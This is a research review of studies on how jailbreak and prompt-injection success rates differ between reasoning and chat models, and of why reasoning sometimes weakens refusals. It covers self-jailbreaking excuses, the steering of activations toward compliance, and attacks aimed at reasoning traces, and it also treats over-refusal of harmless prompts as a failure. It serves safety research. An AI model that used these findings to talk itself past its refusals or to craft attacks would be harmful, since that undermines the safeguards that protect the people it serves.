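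The reasoning models did worse than the chat models on all of the first three rows, which are jailbreaks in the usual sense. Averaged over those 19 probes, their ASR is about 42%, against 36% for the chat models. Their lower ASRs on prompt injection, undisguised requests for malware and the web attack code pulled their overall average down.

The two largest gaps against the reasoning models each come from a single probe. Every model's tree search score is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests that each score is based on just 27 outputs. The attack succeeded in one of V3's outputs and 22 of R1's. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large, but it might be peculiar to the prompts in that probe. The tree search also worked more often on Llama (48.1%) than on its reasoning counterpart, Nemotron (25.9%). Appended text worked 23.1% of the time on Llama and never on Nemotron. It never worked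 on V3 or Qwen2.5-Coder, but it worked 47.4% of the time on R1 and 42.3% of the time on Qwen2.5-Coder's reasoning counterpart.

The models in each pair differ in more than whether they reason. Nemotron is smaller than Llama 3.3 and got its safety training from a different company, Nvidia, where Galinkin works. Qwen2.5-Coder specialises in programming, which may be why it complied with malware requests so often. V3 and R1 have the same size and architecture but were trained differently. Even for that pair, which model is safer depends on the test. R1 complied with malware requests less often than V3 here, while Zhou and colleagues found R1 much less safe than V3 on harmful code.

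Other studies of model families report much larger losses in safety. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared chat models with reasoning models made from them by imitating written-out reasoning, by reinforcement learning, or by distillation from a stronger reasoning model. On a set of adversarial prompts, the distilled models had a safety score (100% minus the attack success rate) of 20%, compared with 80% for the chat models they came from.

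The increase in toxicity looks more like damage from retraining than an effect of reasoning. In models trained to imitate written-out reasoning, Kini and colleagues measured toxicity of 41.9% under neutral instructions, up from 17.7% in the chat models. Models trained by reinforcement learning also reason, but their toxicity reached only 31.4%. The models trained by imitation also refused 82.7% of short, ordinary questions about ethics, up from 0.5%. A model that becomes both more toxic and far more likely to refuse harmless questions has become worse at judging when to refuse, which is a different problem from reasoning its way into complying.

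DeepSeek's later models show a similar gap. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports a jailbreak attack success rate of 9.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 45.3% for V3.2-Speciale, a variant that DeepSeek built for especially demanding reasoning. Without any attack, the rates were 0.3% and 11.7%. V3.2 can also reason, so the difference probably comes more from how DeepSeek trained Speciale than from whether a model reasons.

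### Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning

The largest effect in favour of reasoning comes from *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study of 15 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang sent 2,006 single-message attacks to each model and ran 1,456 multi-turn conversations, containing 6,986 attacks, across all the models. Grok 4.1 Fast is the only model they tested both with and without reasoning.

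The model's multi-turn attack success rate (ASR) was 88.30% without reasoning and 43.47% with it. Its single-turn ASR was 34.15% without reasoning and 23.98% with it. The version without reasoning did badly against all five of the attacker's strategies, so its high ASR doesn't come from a weakness to just one of them.

How precise are these figures? The usual 95% margin of error for a rate p measured on n independent attempts is

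margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Conley and Chang's totals imply about 466 multi-turn attacks per model. But those attacks came from only about 97 conversations per model, and once one attack in a conversation succeeds, later ones are more likely to succeed. Counting each conversation as a single observation is the most cautious approach, since it assumes that the later attacks in a conversation add no information.

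| Grok 4.1 Fast | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Fall in ASR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn, n = 466 attacks | 88.3% ± 2.9 | 43.5% ± 4.5 | 44.8 ± 5.4 |
| Multi-turn, n = 97 conversations | 88.3% ± 6.4 | 43.5% ± 9.9 | 44.8 ± 11.8 |
| Single-turn, n = 2,006 attacks | 34.2% ± 2.1 | 24.0% ± 1.9 | 10.2 ± 2.8 |

Even on the cautious count, the true fall in multi-turn ASR is between about 33 and 57 points, so sampling error casts little doubt on the result. A more serious objection is that the two versions may differ in ways other than reasoning.

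Conley and Chang describe the difference as a single configuration flag on an otherwise identical model. xAI wrote in *Grok 4 Fast* (2025), its announcement of the previous model, that the same weights handle both modes and that system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) steer between them. Its announcement of the newer model, *Grok 4.1 Fast and Agent Tools API* (2025), mentions only "two variants". These probably share weights, as their predecessors did, but xAI has not confirmed it.

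Hidden instructions could also affect the result. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company's developer service put a fixed reminder of its safety policy before every conversation with that model. With this reminder, the model reasoned explicitly about the policy and refused far more harmful requests. If xAI did the same for Grok 4.1 Fast, Cisco may have measured the benefit of reasoning about a written safety policy, which could be much larger than the benefit of reasoning alone. A model run without such a policy might not improve as much.

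Services that resell the model may add further differences. Microsoft's catalogue page *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning* states that its deployment includes a safety prompt that customers cannot turn off. For the non-reasoning version, Microsoft requires customers to supply safety messages themselves (*grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning*). A comparison of the two on Microsoft's service might therefore partly reflect their different safety prompts. Microsoft independently found that the non-reasoning version had significantly higher jailbreak success rates than other models it offers, which supports the first half of Cisco's result.

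Cisco sells AI security products, which is a reason for some caution about how high its attack success rates are overall, especially as it chose many of the prompts for being difficult. It is less of a reason to doubt the gap between two versions of Grok, because Cisco doesn't obviously benefit from making one look better than the other.

Despite the gap, the reasoning version still isn't safe, as it had the third-highest multi-turn ASR of the 15 models. Multi-turn attacks succeeded less often against Amazon's chat models Nova Lite (28.9%) and Nova Micro (30.9%), and they succeeded 73.4% of the time against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which reasons.

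### Other models with a switch

xAI's own tests do not show the benefit that Cisco found. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) covers Grok 4.1, a different model from Grok 4.1 Fast, in a thinking and a non-thinking configuration. Single-message jailbreaks got an answer 2% of the time with thinking and 0% without. On AgentHarm, a test of plainly malicious tasks for models with tools, the model complied 14% of the time with thinking and 4% without. For Grok 4 Fast, two months earlier, both modes had been within a percentage point of zero on jailbreaks, and the reasoning mode did slightly better on AgentHarm, at 8% against 10%.

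These cards are weaker evidence about jailbreaks than their precise figures make them seem. xAI tested single messages built from its own templates, and hardly any worked in either mode, so the results don't help much in predicting which mode would resist a determined attacker longer. Cisco's single messages succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast 24% to 34% of the time, and the biggest gap appeared only in multi-turn conversations, which xAI's refusal tests didn't include.

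Most of the remaining evidence comes from Qwen3, whose users can switch thinking on or off in the same downloaded weights. In *The Cost of Thinking*, Yang (2025) tested four small versions with four types of attack on two sets of harmful requests. The results for one attack are nearly identical on both sets, which looks like a copying error. Counting them once leaves 28 comparisons. Thinking raised the ASR in 25 of them, lowered it in two and made no difference in one. In Qwen3 8B, the largest version tested, an automated search for a jailbreak succeeded 22.9% of the time without thinking and 40.2% with it. Both decreases came from the 1.7B version, when the attacker filled the prompt with examples of harmful answers.

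Yang also tested two hosted models whose thinking can be turned on or off, Alibaba's Qwen-plus and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-flash. Thinking raised the ASR in 12 of 16 comparisons, lowered it in two and left it at zero in two. Yang tested these models with prompts that had already worked on open-weight models. More of those successes probably came from models that were thinking, in which case the selection favoured attacks that suit thinking models.

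A more general problem is that Yang's judges seem to have read the thinking traces as well as the answers, since their instructions include a sample answer with its trace. A model that worked through a harmful method in its trace and then refused could therefore have counted as jailbroken, while the same model answering without reasoning would have had no trace to flag. This doesn't matter much if users can read the traces, but it exaggerates the risk if they can't. The finding that models are easier to jailbreak when they reason is too consistent to dismiss for this reason, but the size of the gaps is doubtful.

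*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) found smaller increases in larger versions of Qwen3, using 2,000 harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak collection and a different judge.

| Model | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 35.4% | 41.4% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 32.3% | 35.6% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.9% | 41.5% | 10.6 |

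If the two rates in each row were independent, the margin of error on the increase would be about 3 points, so the 14B model's increase is only just distinguishable from chance, while the other two clearly are. The increase shows no steady trend with model size.

*SafeRBench* (2025) also compared Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, but its results were more mixed. Thinking made the smallest model and the 235B model riskier, but it made the mid-sized ones safer, with more refusals and less usable harmful detail. This partly contradicts *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, which found more harmful answers at every size from 8B to 32B. The two studies did not measure quite the same thing, since *SafeRBench* rated how dangerous and usable the outputs were as well as counting refusals. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to draw any rule about model size from Qwen3.

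Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* compares two Claude models with and without extended thinking on plain harmful requests. Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.45% of them in standard mode and 99.06% with extended thinking. The older Opus 4 scored 96.88% and 97.67%. Both gains were under a percentage point, and the margins of error overlapped. The test included no jailbreak attempts, so these results don't directly measure how easily either model is jailbroken.

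### Does more thinking help?

OpenAI has reported that its own models resist several kinds of attack better when given more time to think, as would be expected if thinking gave a model more chances to recognise a harmful request. Tests with attacks that target the reasoning itself have not found this improvement.

*Strong but Brittle* (2025) ran three such attacks on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort. Two of the attacks had an ASR above 85% at every level, and the third was weaker but also changed little. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found an ASR of 76% against GPT-5-mini at low effort and 68% at high effort. That gap is four requests out of the 50 tested at each level, and its margin of error is more than 17 points, so the test is too small to show whether effort made any difference.

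*JevBreak* (2026), a much newer study of prompt injection, helps to explain why effort has no uniform effect. It tested a model at several effort levels with planted text. Some of the text gave the model an order, and some stated a false result as though an earlier step in the process had produced it. With reasoning, the number of attacks that succeeded with an order alone fell from 105 to 17, but plainly stated false results succeeded more often, 44.8% of the time compared with 36.1% without reasoning. Orders appeared in 17% of successful attacks at both low and high effort, so most of the drop in order-only attacks came from reasoning at all, not from reasoning longer.

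This makes sense if reasoning helps a model detect attempts to command it but also leads it to build on whatever it treats as fact. Prompt injection isn't the same as jailbreaking, but the pattern resembles Krishna and colleagues' finding that the reasoning models did better on blatant attacks and worse on most of the subtler ones.

### How much difference does reasoning make?

In on/off tests of Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or more, thinking typically raised the ASR by 2 to 17 points, though *SafeRBench* found some cases where it improved safety. In Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning lowered the ASR by 10 points for single messages and by about 45 points in conversations. Reasoning therefore doesn't inherently make a model easier or harder to jailbreak. The difference most likely comes from what each developer trained or instructed its model to think about. xAI says that Grok 4 Fast reasons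 about a safety policy it is given, whereas Yang searched the reasoning traces of Qwen3 models for explicit safety checks and found almost none.

The effect of reasoning also depends on the type of attack. Reasoning tends to help when the harm is obvious, as with malware requests, and is least dependable against automated searches and attacks aimed at the reasoning itself. The evidence on multi-turn attacks comes almost entirely from one model, which is a serious gap because Cisco's result suggests that reasoning might help most against them. Someone could test this cheaply by running the same conversations against Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, and with and without a safety policy in the prompt.

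The jailbreak comparisons also rarely report how often each mode refuses harmless requests. Ri and colleagues found that thinking reduces one of two errors, complying with harmful requests or refusing harmless ones, but increases the other. xAI says that reasoning makes Grok 4 Fast's refusals more precise, but gives no over-refusal rate to support this.

Successful attacks may also do more harm when the model reasons. Attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeed less often with reasoning, but the harmful answers would have to be about twice as bad to cancel that advantage in conversations, and 1.4 times as bad for single messages. A jailbreak would also remove some of the ability that reasoning adds. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced the accuracy of Anthropic's stronger models most on the tasks that depend most on reasoning. Qwen3 has no such trade-off, since thinking mostly makes attacks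 on it succeed more often and may also give attackers better answers.

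## Why does reasoning sometimes weaken a refusal?

When a reasoning model helps with a harmful request, it has often already written in its thinking trace that the request is harmful. The model therefore seems to recognise the harm but fail to act on that knowledge, and researchers disagree about why. Some blame the mathematics and programming exercises that taught the model to reason. Others think the model has largely settled on its answer before the trace begins, or that a long trace gives attackers more text to influence.

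Some of the evidence for these explanations, such as results from probes, is only correlational. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally at each token) and predicts whether the model will refuse. An accurate prediction does not show what caused the refusal. An intervention can show a cause, because researchers change one thing, such as a sentence in the reasoning trace or the activations themselves, and check whether the answer changes.

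### Harmless training, weaker refusals

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, gave 313 undisguised harmful requests to nine open-weight reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models included two distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning, and three versions of s1.1, which its developers made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on only 1,000 worked problems. Although their reasoning training had been harmless, the nine models complied with 60% to 95% of the requests. The chat models they were built from complied with fewer than 5%.

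In 20% to 60% of these failures, the trace contained what Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking, in which the model invents an innocent reason for the request. For example, when asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model supposed that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences. In other traces, models supposed that the request was for a story or teaching, or speculated about legal exceptions. The training data for s1.1 contained none of the phrases that typically mark such excuses, so the model did not simply copy the excuses from that data.

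The failure rates are probably somewhat too high. Yong and Bach counted any answer that scored at least 2 out of 5 for harmfulness, a score that an answer can get with only one useful detail. They also fixed the thinking at 500 tokens, compared with up to 8,000 in their tests of reasoning ability. But these choices can't explain the gap between the reasoning models and their chat counterparts, which is much too large.

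The models could still recognise harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the trace contained a correct statement that the request was harmful or illegal. When asked directly, the models also labelled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe. This is weaker evidence, because every request in the set was harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* likewise found that reasoning models can recognise harm and that their failures arise mainly in the reasoning steps.

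Yong and Bach had Qwen2.5 7B comply with requests in some runs and refuse in others, and took the difference between its average activations in the two cases. This difference is a direction in activation space, and a model's position along it measures how inclined it is to comply. They built a second score in the same way for how harmful the model takes a request to be. At the end of a harmful prompt, the compliance score was strongly negative in Qwen2.5 7B and strongly positive in its reasoning-trained version, s1.1-7B. Reasoning training had therefore made the model more inclined to comply even before it started its reasoning trace.

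The reasoning trace then pushes the model further toward complying. Yong and Bach took 102 hand-labelled traces, stopped each at a self-jailbreaking sentence, and had the model rewrite that sentence until it no longer made an excuse for complying. They left everything before it unchanged.

| Sentence | Change in compliance score | Change in perceived-harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
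| Rewritten | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

This intervention shows that the excuse itself changes the model's internal state, and a second one links that state to the answer. Without any intervention, s1.1-7B gave at least a usable outline in about 90% of these cases. The harder Yong and Bach pushed its activations towards "harmful" just after the excuse, the more often it refused.

The damage also takes little training data to repair, at least for plain requests. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from the original Qwen model with 50 examples of safety reasoning mixed into the 1,000 problems. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss on science and mathematics tests. About 37% of the retrained model's safe answers still followed a trace that contained an excuse, but the model had become less compliant overall, so an excuse no longer determined whether it gave a harmful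 answer. The evaluation included no harmless requests, so it doesn't show whether the model also began to refuse those.

### Is it the reasoning or just the retraining?

Any further training can damage a model's refusals, so the drop in safety from Llama 3.3 to R1-70B could not show that reasoning was to blame. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) controlled for this by training models on mathematics problems with written-out solutions and, separately, on the same text with a task that required only copying. The share of harmful answers rose by 5.27 percentage points after the mathematics training and fell by 0.05 points after the copying. This is evidence that not all retraining does the same damage, though the control is imperfect because copying is so easy that it may have changed the models less in every respect.

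The style of the reasoning seems to matter more than its subject. Yan and colleagues noticed that harmful answers often followed lazy reasoning, in which the model confirmed its first idea without checking it, fell back on a familiar shortcut or followed only part of its instructions. They had another model rewrite a set of long mathematics solutions in two versions, one with these habits and one without. Across eight models, training on the lazy version raised the share of harmful answers by an average of about 15 percentage points. Training on the careful version raised it by about 2, and five of the eight models became safer. Self-jailbreaking looks like the same habit, since the model assumes something convenient about the user without evidence.

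Reinforcement learning may do less damage than imitation. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied training that rewards only answers a program can check, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. They treat each answer as following one of several possible paths. Let s be the chance that a path is safe, g the chance that it earns the reward, and β the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies the probability of each path by a weight w = exp(g ÷ β) and rescales the total to 1. The change in the model's safety is then at most

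|Cov(s, w)| ÷ E[w]

where Cov is the covariance, which measures how far safety and reward rise and fall together, and E is the average. If safe paths earn rewards as often as unsafe ones, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. If careless paths solve more problems, the model drifts towards them.

The proof considers one prompt at a time. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on mathematics could still change how it answers a request about weapons, and the theorem does little to rule that out. Cho and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on five sets of harmful prompts, and report that this training maintained or improved their safety. Some of those models started from raw pretrained networks, which presumably had few refusals to lose. Kini and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning raised toxicity less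 than imitation did is consistent with Cho and colleagues' result.

The exception is UniReason, a 14-billion-parameter model in Yong and Bach's set. It learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone and still jailbroke itself, so reinforcement learning evidently can preserve refusals but doesn't always do so.

### Does the model decide before it thinks?

A more radical explanation is that the reasoning has little effect on whether the model refuses. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones that sound dangerous. Four classifiers voted on whether each final answer was a refusal. The researchers then trained a probe to predict that result from the model's activations at the first token of the trace, before the model had written any visible reasoning.

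AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the probe separates refusals from answers. It is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen prompt that the model went on to refuse than to one that it went on to answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe reached 0.84 to 0.95 across the four models. Its yes-or-no predictions were right 76% to 88% of the time, with refusals and answers weighted equally. A similar classifier that saw only the first word of the trace did little better than chance, so the information was in the activations rather than in that word. Probes at earlier positions did poorly until close to the end of the prompt.

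Ri and colleagues then asked how much the rest of the trace could change. They sampled eight traces for each prompt, cut each one off after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length, and had the model write eight final answers from each cut. If q is the share of those eight answers that refuse, then

continuation variance = 4 × q × (1 − q), averaged over the traces

The variance is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. If seven of the eight are refusals, q is 0.875 and the variance is 4 × 0.875 × 0.125 ≈ 0.44, the smallest possible value above zero. Deciding each answer by coin flip would give an average variance of 0.875. With only the first 20% of the trace, every model's average variance was below 0.2, so more than half of the shortened traces must have led to eight identical decisions.

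Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the trace. The formula doesn't quite establish this, because it measures how much the answers agree at a single point in the trace. If all eight answers complied at 20% and all eight refused at 100%, the variance would be zero at both points even though the decision had reversed. Their comparison of the same models with thinking on and off supports the conclusion better. With 32 answers per prompt in each mode, thinking changed the majority decision on at most 30% of prompts, and in some cases on only 3%.

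The changes that did occur were not improvements overall.

| Model | Harmful prompts answered, thinking on (%) | Harmless prompts refused, thinking on (%) | Effect of turning thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 | 6.0 | answers more of both |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 | 21.2 | answers more of both |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 | 38.5 | answers more of both |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 | 44.9 | refuses more of both |

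No model reduced both kinds of error by the majority measure. Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception under a looser measure that counts any shift in the refusal rate. Making the models think past their natural stopping point hardly changed the results.

The traces can suggest more deliberation than the models actually do. In 15% to 34% of them, the text switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Ri and colleagues sampled 100 final answers before and after each switch, and found that 71% to 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the answers. About three quarters came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. The switches that did have an effect nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text suggested, so the models do occasionally deliberate about safety.

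Ri and colleagues chose difficult prompts. Of the 2,500 harmful ones, 2,000 were ready-made jailbreak-style prompts from the WildJailbreak collection and 500 were adversarial prompts written by experts. But nobody searched for attacks on these particular models or adapted to their replies, so the results apply to fixed attacks, not to an attacker who changes approach when the first attempt fails.

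### How much the trace can still decide

A probe could predict a model's decision simply by detecting how blatant the request is, even if the model hasn't made the decision yet. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, therefore tested whether different reasoning traces for the same prompt lead to different outcomes. They had four models write five traces for each of 1,946 clearly harmful or borderline prompts, and five answers for each trace. Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, were also in Ri and colleagues' study.

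If one reasoning trace for a prompt always led to refusal and another always led to compliance, the answers to that prompt would vary widely overall but not once the trace was fixed. Every model tested showed this pattern to some degree. For GPT-OSS-20B, fixing the trace reduced the average standard deviation to 0.003 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1, so the trace almost completely determined the answer. A model's activations at the end of a prompt are the same each time it reads that prompt, so if it refuses in one run and complies in another, the difference must come from the text it wrote between the prompt and its answer.

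Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked at prompts for which the trace clearly determined whether the model complied. In a Llama model distilled from R1, the first sentence of the trace was often decisive. Two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations each, and they had a similar effect on a second model distilled from R1. Both models may have learned this sensitivity from R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, whose developer had trained it to reason about safety policies, the decision formed gradually.

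The two studies are compatible if the choice to refuse or comply is effectively settled by the end of the prompt for most requests, and during the reasoning trace for a minority. That minority may matter more than its size suggests, because attackers look for wording that makes a refusal uncertain.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, locate the failure near the end of the reasoning trace. They trained a probe to score, token by token, how strongly a model's activations indicate a refusal. In poorly aligned models, including two distilled from R1, the score stayed about as high as in well-aligned models through most of the trace, then fell sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop.

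Yin and colleagues traced the collapse in refusals to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling about 3% of the heads cut the attack success rate to below 10%. The rate had been about 31% on one set of plain harmful requests. This shows that those heads contribute to the failure, but they warn that disabling the heads could also damage other abilities.

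The high score in the middle of the trace is harder to interpret. The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it may partly detect a harmful topic rather than an intention to refuse. On that reading, the models recognise the harm throughout but never firmly intend to refuse, which would fit Yong and Bach's results well. A detector in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) also found signs of harmful intent in Qwen3-8B before any thinking, and the pattern was almost the same with thinking on or off.

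### More text for an attacker to influence

Researchers at Oxford, Anthropic, Stanford and elsewhere found that very long reasoning can dilute a model's internal safety signal until the model answers harmful requests, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Smarter, Not Safer* (2025). A reasoning model uses its own reasoning trace as input when it writes the answer, so anything that changes the trace can change the answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiment with opening sentences shows that even a small change can be enough.

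Longer reasoning does not seem to be dangerous in itself, however. Yin and colleagues got more refusals from poorly aligned models by cutting their thinking short, but Ri and colleagues found little change when they forced other models to think for longer. In Yan and colleagues' training experiment, the lazy and careful solutions were similar in length but had very different effects. The content of the extra text, and whether an attacker can influence it, probably matter more than its length.

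### When reasoning exposes a disguised request

Reasoning can also strengthen a refusal, because it gives a model time to work out what a request is really for. A chat model has to refuse or comply in the first words of its answer, which may be too soon if a harmful request looks like a puzzle or a piece of fiction. A reasoning model can first restate the request in plain terms and then judge it. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* acknowledges that its detector, which reads only the prompt, would miss a request whose harm becomes apparent only after several steps of deduction. For such a request, the reasoning trace may be the first place where the harm is visible.

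Results for GPT-OSS-20B provide some support for this. Of the four models Ri and colleagues tested, it was the only one that answered fewer of the harmful prompts with thinking on, and most of those prompts were disguised. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe GPT-OSS-20B's training as teaching it to recall and apply written safety policies in its reasoning trace. But thinking also made it refuse more harmless prompts, so it may have become more suspicious in general rather than better at telling disguised requests from innocent ones.

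Yong and Bach's repaired models provide more evidence. The 50 safety examples used to repair them contained only undisguised harmful requests, yet the models also became much more resistant to several kinds of jailbreak.

| Harmful answers (%) | s1.1-7B | s1.1-7B with 50 safety examples | Llama 8B trained to reason | Llama 8B with 50 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 80.2 | 4.9 | 81.7 | 8.1 |
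| Three simple attacks | 85.4 to 92.1 | 14.3 to 16.8 | 87.2 to 93.8 | 14.4 to 17.2 |
| WildJailbreak prompts | 90.7 | 19.7 | 94.1 | 24.6 |

This is consistent with the models having learned to examine the intent behind a request, but a general drop in compliance would produce much the same table. The disguised prompts also still worked three or four times as often as the plain ones. *Reasoning-to-Defend* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is among the papers that base a training method on the idea that safety-aware reasoning can resist jailbreaks.

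An experiment on one small model shows more directly that a reasoning trace can protect a refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of a Llama model distilled from R1 to push it towards complying with 100 harmful requests that it had always refused.

| Activations | Thinking trace | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | original | 0% |
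| Altered | original | 39% |
| Altered | removed | 70% |
| Altered | rewritten by the altered model | 94% |
| Unaltered | rewritten by the altered model | 48% |

With the original trace in place, the interference succeeded much less often than with no trace, so the trace was helping the model to refuse. But a trace written under the interference had the opposite effect, and on its own led the model to answer nearly half of the requests. In this model, then, the trace strengthens whichever decision its content favours. The requests were plain, so the experiment doesn't show that the trace helped the model recognise disguised requests. Yang and colleagues also did not test which sentences in the trace were responsible for these effects.

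### Which explanations rest on interventions?

Changing a model's activations requires access to its parameters, and researchers outside AI companies have done this mainly on open-weight models with a few billion parameters. None of the studies above establishes what makes a leading proprietary model refuse.

| Explanation | What interventions show | What remains a correlation or an inference |
|---|---|---|
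| Reasoning training weakens refusals | Changing the training data raises or lowers harmful compliance, and rewriting an excuse changes the model's internal state | The share of failures that self-jailbreaking causes |
| The decision comes before the reasoning | Turning thinking on leaves most outcomes unchanged, but different traces can reverse some of them | That activations at the first token already contain a decision, and not just signs of how harmful the request looks |
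| The refusal collapses at the end of the trace | Disabling a few attention heads restores many refusals | That the model intended to refuse until then |
| Longer traces are weaker | Cutting thinking short helped some models, while extending it hardly affected others | That length, and not content, is responsible |
| Reasoning exposes disguised intent | Removing the trace made one model's refusals easier to override | That models refuse disguised requests because the trace uncovers their purpose |

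## Can training make a reasoning model harder to jailbreak, and what does it cost in usefulness?

Training can make a reasoning model much harder to jailbreak, and for a small open-weight model it can take as little as an hour on one graphics card. The loss of usefulness varies widely. One training set cut a model's average score on reasoning tests by half, while some later methods left such scores intact. Several methods also made models refuse many more harmless questions. The best-known method, from OpenAI, relies on the idea that a reasoning model can use some of its thinking time to consult a policy.

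### Teaching the model a written policy

Developers usually have written rules for refusals but use them only to label training examples, so the model has to work out the rules for itself. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a model the text of the rules and how to apply them in its thinking trace. It has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
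2. It gives this model safety-related prompts with the relevant part of the policy placed in front, and collects traces and answers that refer to the policy. A judge model that can see the policy filters out the poor ones. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts.
3. It fine-tunes the model on these prompts, traces and answers.
4. It continues with reinforcement learning, in which the same judge, still with the policy in view, scores the model's attempts.

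The second step deletes the policy from the prompt, so the model learns from traces that cite a policy it cannot see and has to memorise the policy and bring it up unaided. Nobody has to write the traces or answers by hand.

In an example published by OpenAI, a user sent o1 a request in a simple letter code and told it not to print the decoded text. In its trace, o1 decoded the message, identified that the user wanted to hide payments from the police, recalled the policy on helping with crimes and refused. This is a single example that OpenAI chose.

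In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and other leading chat models while refusing fewer harmless prompts. The jailbreak measure, goodness@0.1, applies every jailbreak in a collection to each harmful request and averages only the worst tenth of the responses. With 35 jailbreaks, three or four bad answers are enough to give a request a low score, even if the model handled all the others perfectly.

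These results are now mainly of historical interest. Comparing o1 with GPT-4o also doesn't show how much the policy training contributed, because o1 was more capable. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, more than half of the jailbreak prompts succeeded against o3-mini, a model from the same series as o1.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's successor to the method, which keeps the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning stages but changes what the judge rewards. OpenAI says all its GPT-5 models use this successor, and the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes that model's safety approach as similar to that of earlier models in the series. OpenAI says "new robustness safety training techniques" made GPT-6 Astra significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. That description doesn't show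 how much of the 2024 method GPT-6 Astra still uses.

Outsiders can examine the method most easily in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. Yamaguchi and colleagues identify the smaller one, GPT-OSS-20B, as a product of deliberative alignment, but they found no documented safety training of this kind for the small models distilled from R1. Li, Zhen and colleagues (*What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, 2026) tested 32 open-weight models on five sets of harmful prompts, some of which included jailbreaks, and scored each model by its worst result under several further attacks. GPT-OSS-20B ranked safest and the larger gpt-oss model ranked third. The R1 distillations were among the least safe, and were consistently less safe than the models they came from.

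Li and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning makes models safer, but safety training probably explains more of the ranking than reasoning does. GPT-OSS-20B also did very well in its fast mode, and one of the five safest models, Google's Gemma 3 27B, is a chat model. gpt-oss is still vulnerable to attacks aimed at its reasoning, and Ri and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B often refuses harmless prompts that sound dangerous. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to the base model and tries to correct it while the model is running, which suggests that deliberative alignment teaches safe behaviour without fully removing what the base model learned.

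### Which attacks weaken when a model thinks for longer?

More time to think should help a model apply a policy it has learned. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* by giving o1-preview and o1-mini different amounts of computation for thinking, without training either model against the attacks.

Many of the tests did not involve harmful requests. In some, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while the attacker tried to make it answer 42, or the correct answer plus one. Because the attacker was aiming for an exact number, there was no doubt about whether an attack had succeeded.

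| Attack | Effect of more thinking |
|---|---|
| Many examples of the wrong behaviour, on mathematics problems | Success falls towards zero, sometimes after an initial rise |
| Program that adapts over up to 25 attempts, on mathematics problems | Success falls |
| Instructions planted in a web page | Success falls to zero in most settings |
| Numerical inputs optimised with access to the model's parameters | Success falls on nearly all tasks, but a strong enough attack still works |
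| 35 known jailbreaks, on harmful requests | Resistance rises almost steadily |
| The same adaptive program, on harmful requests | Little sign of improvement |

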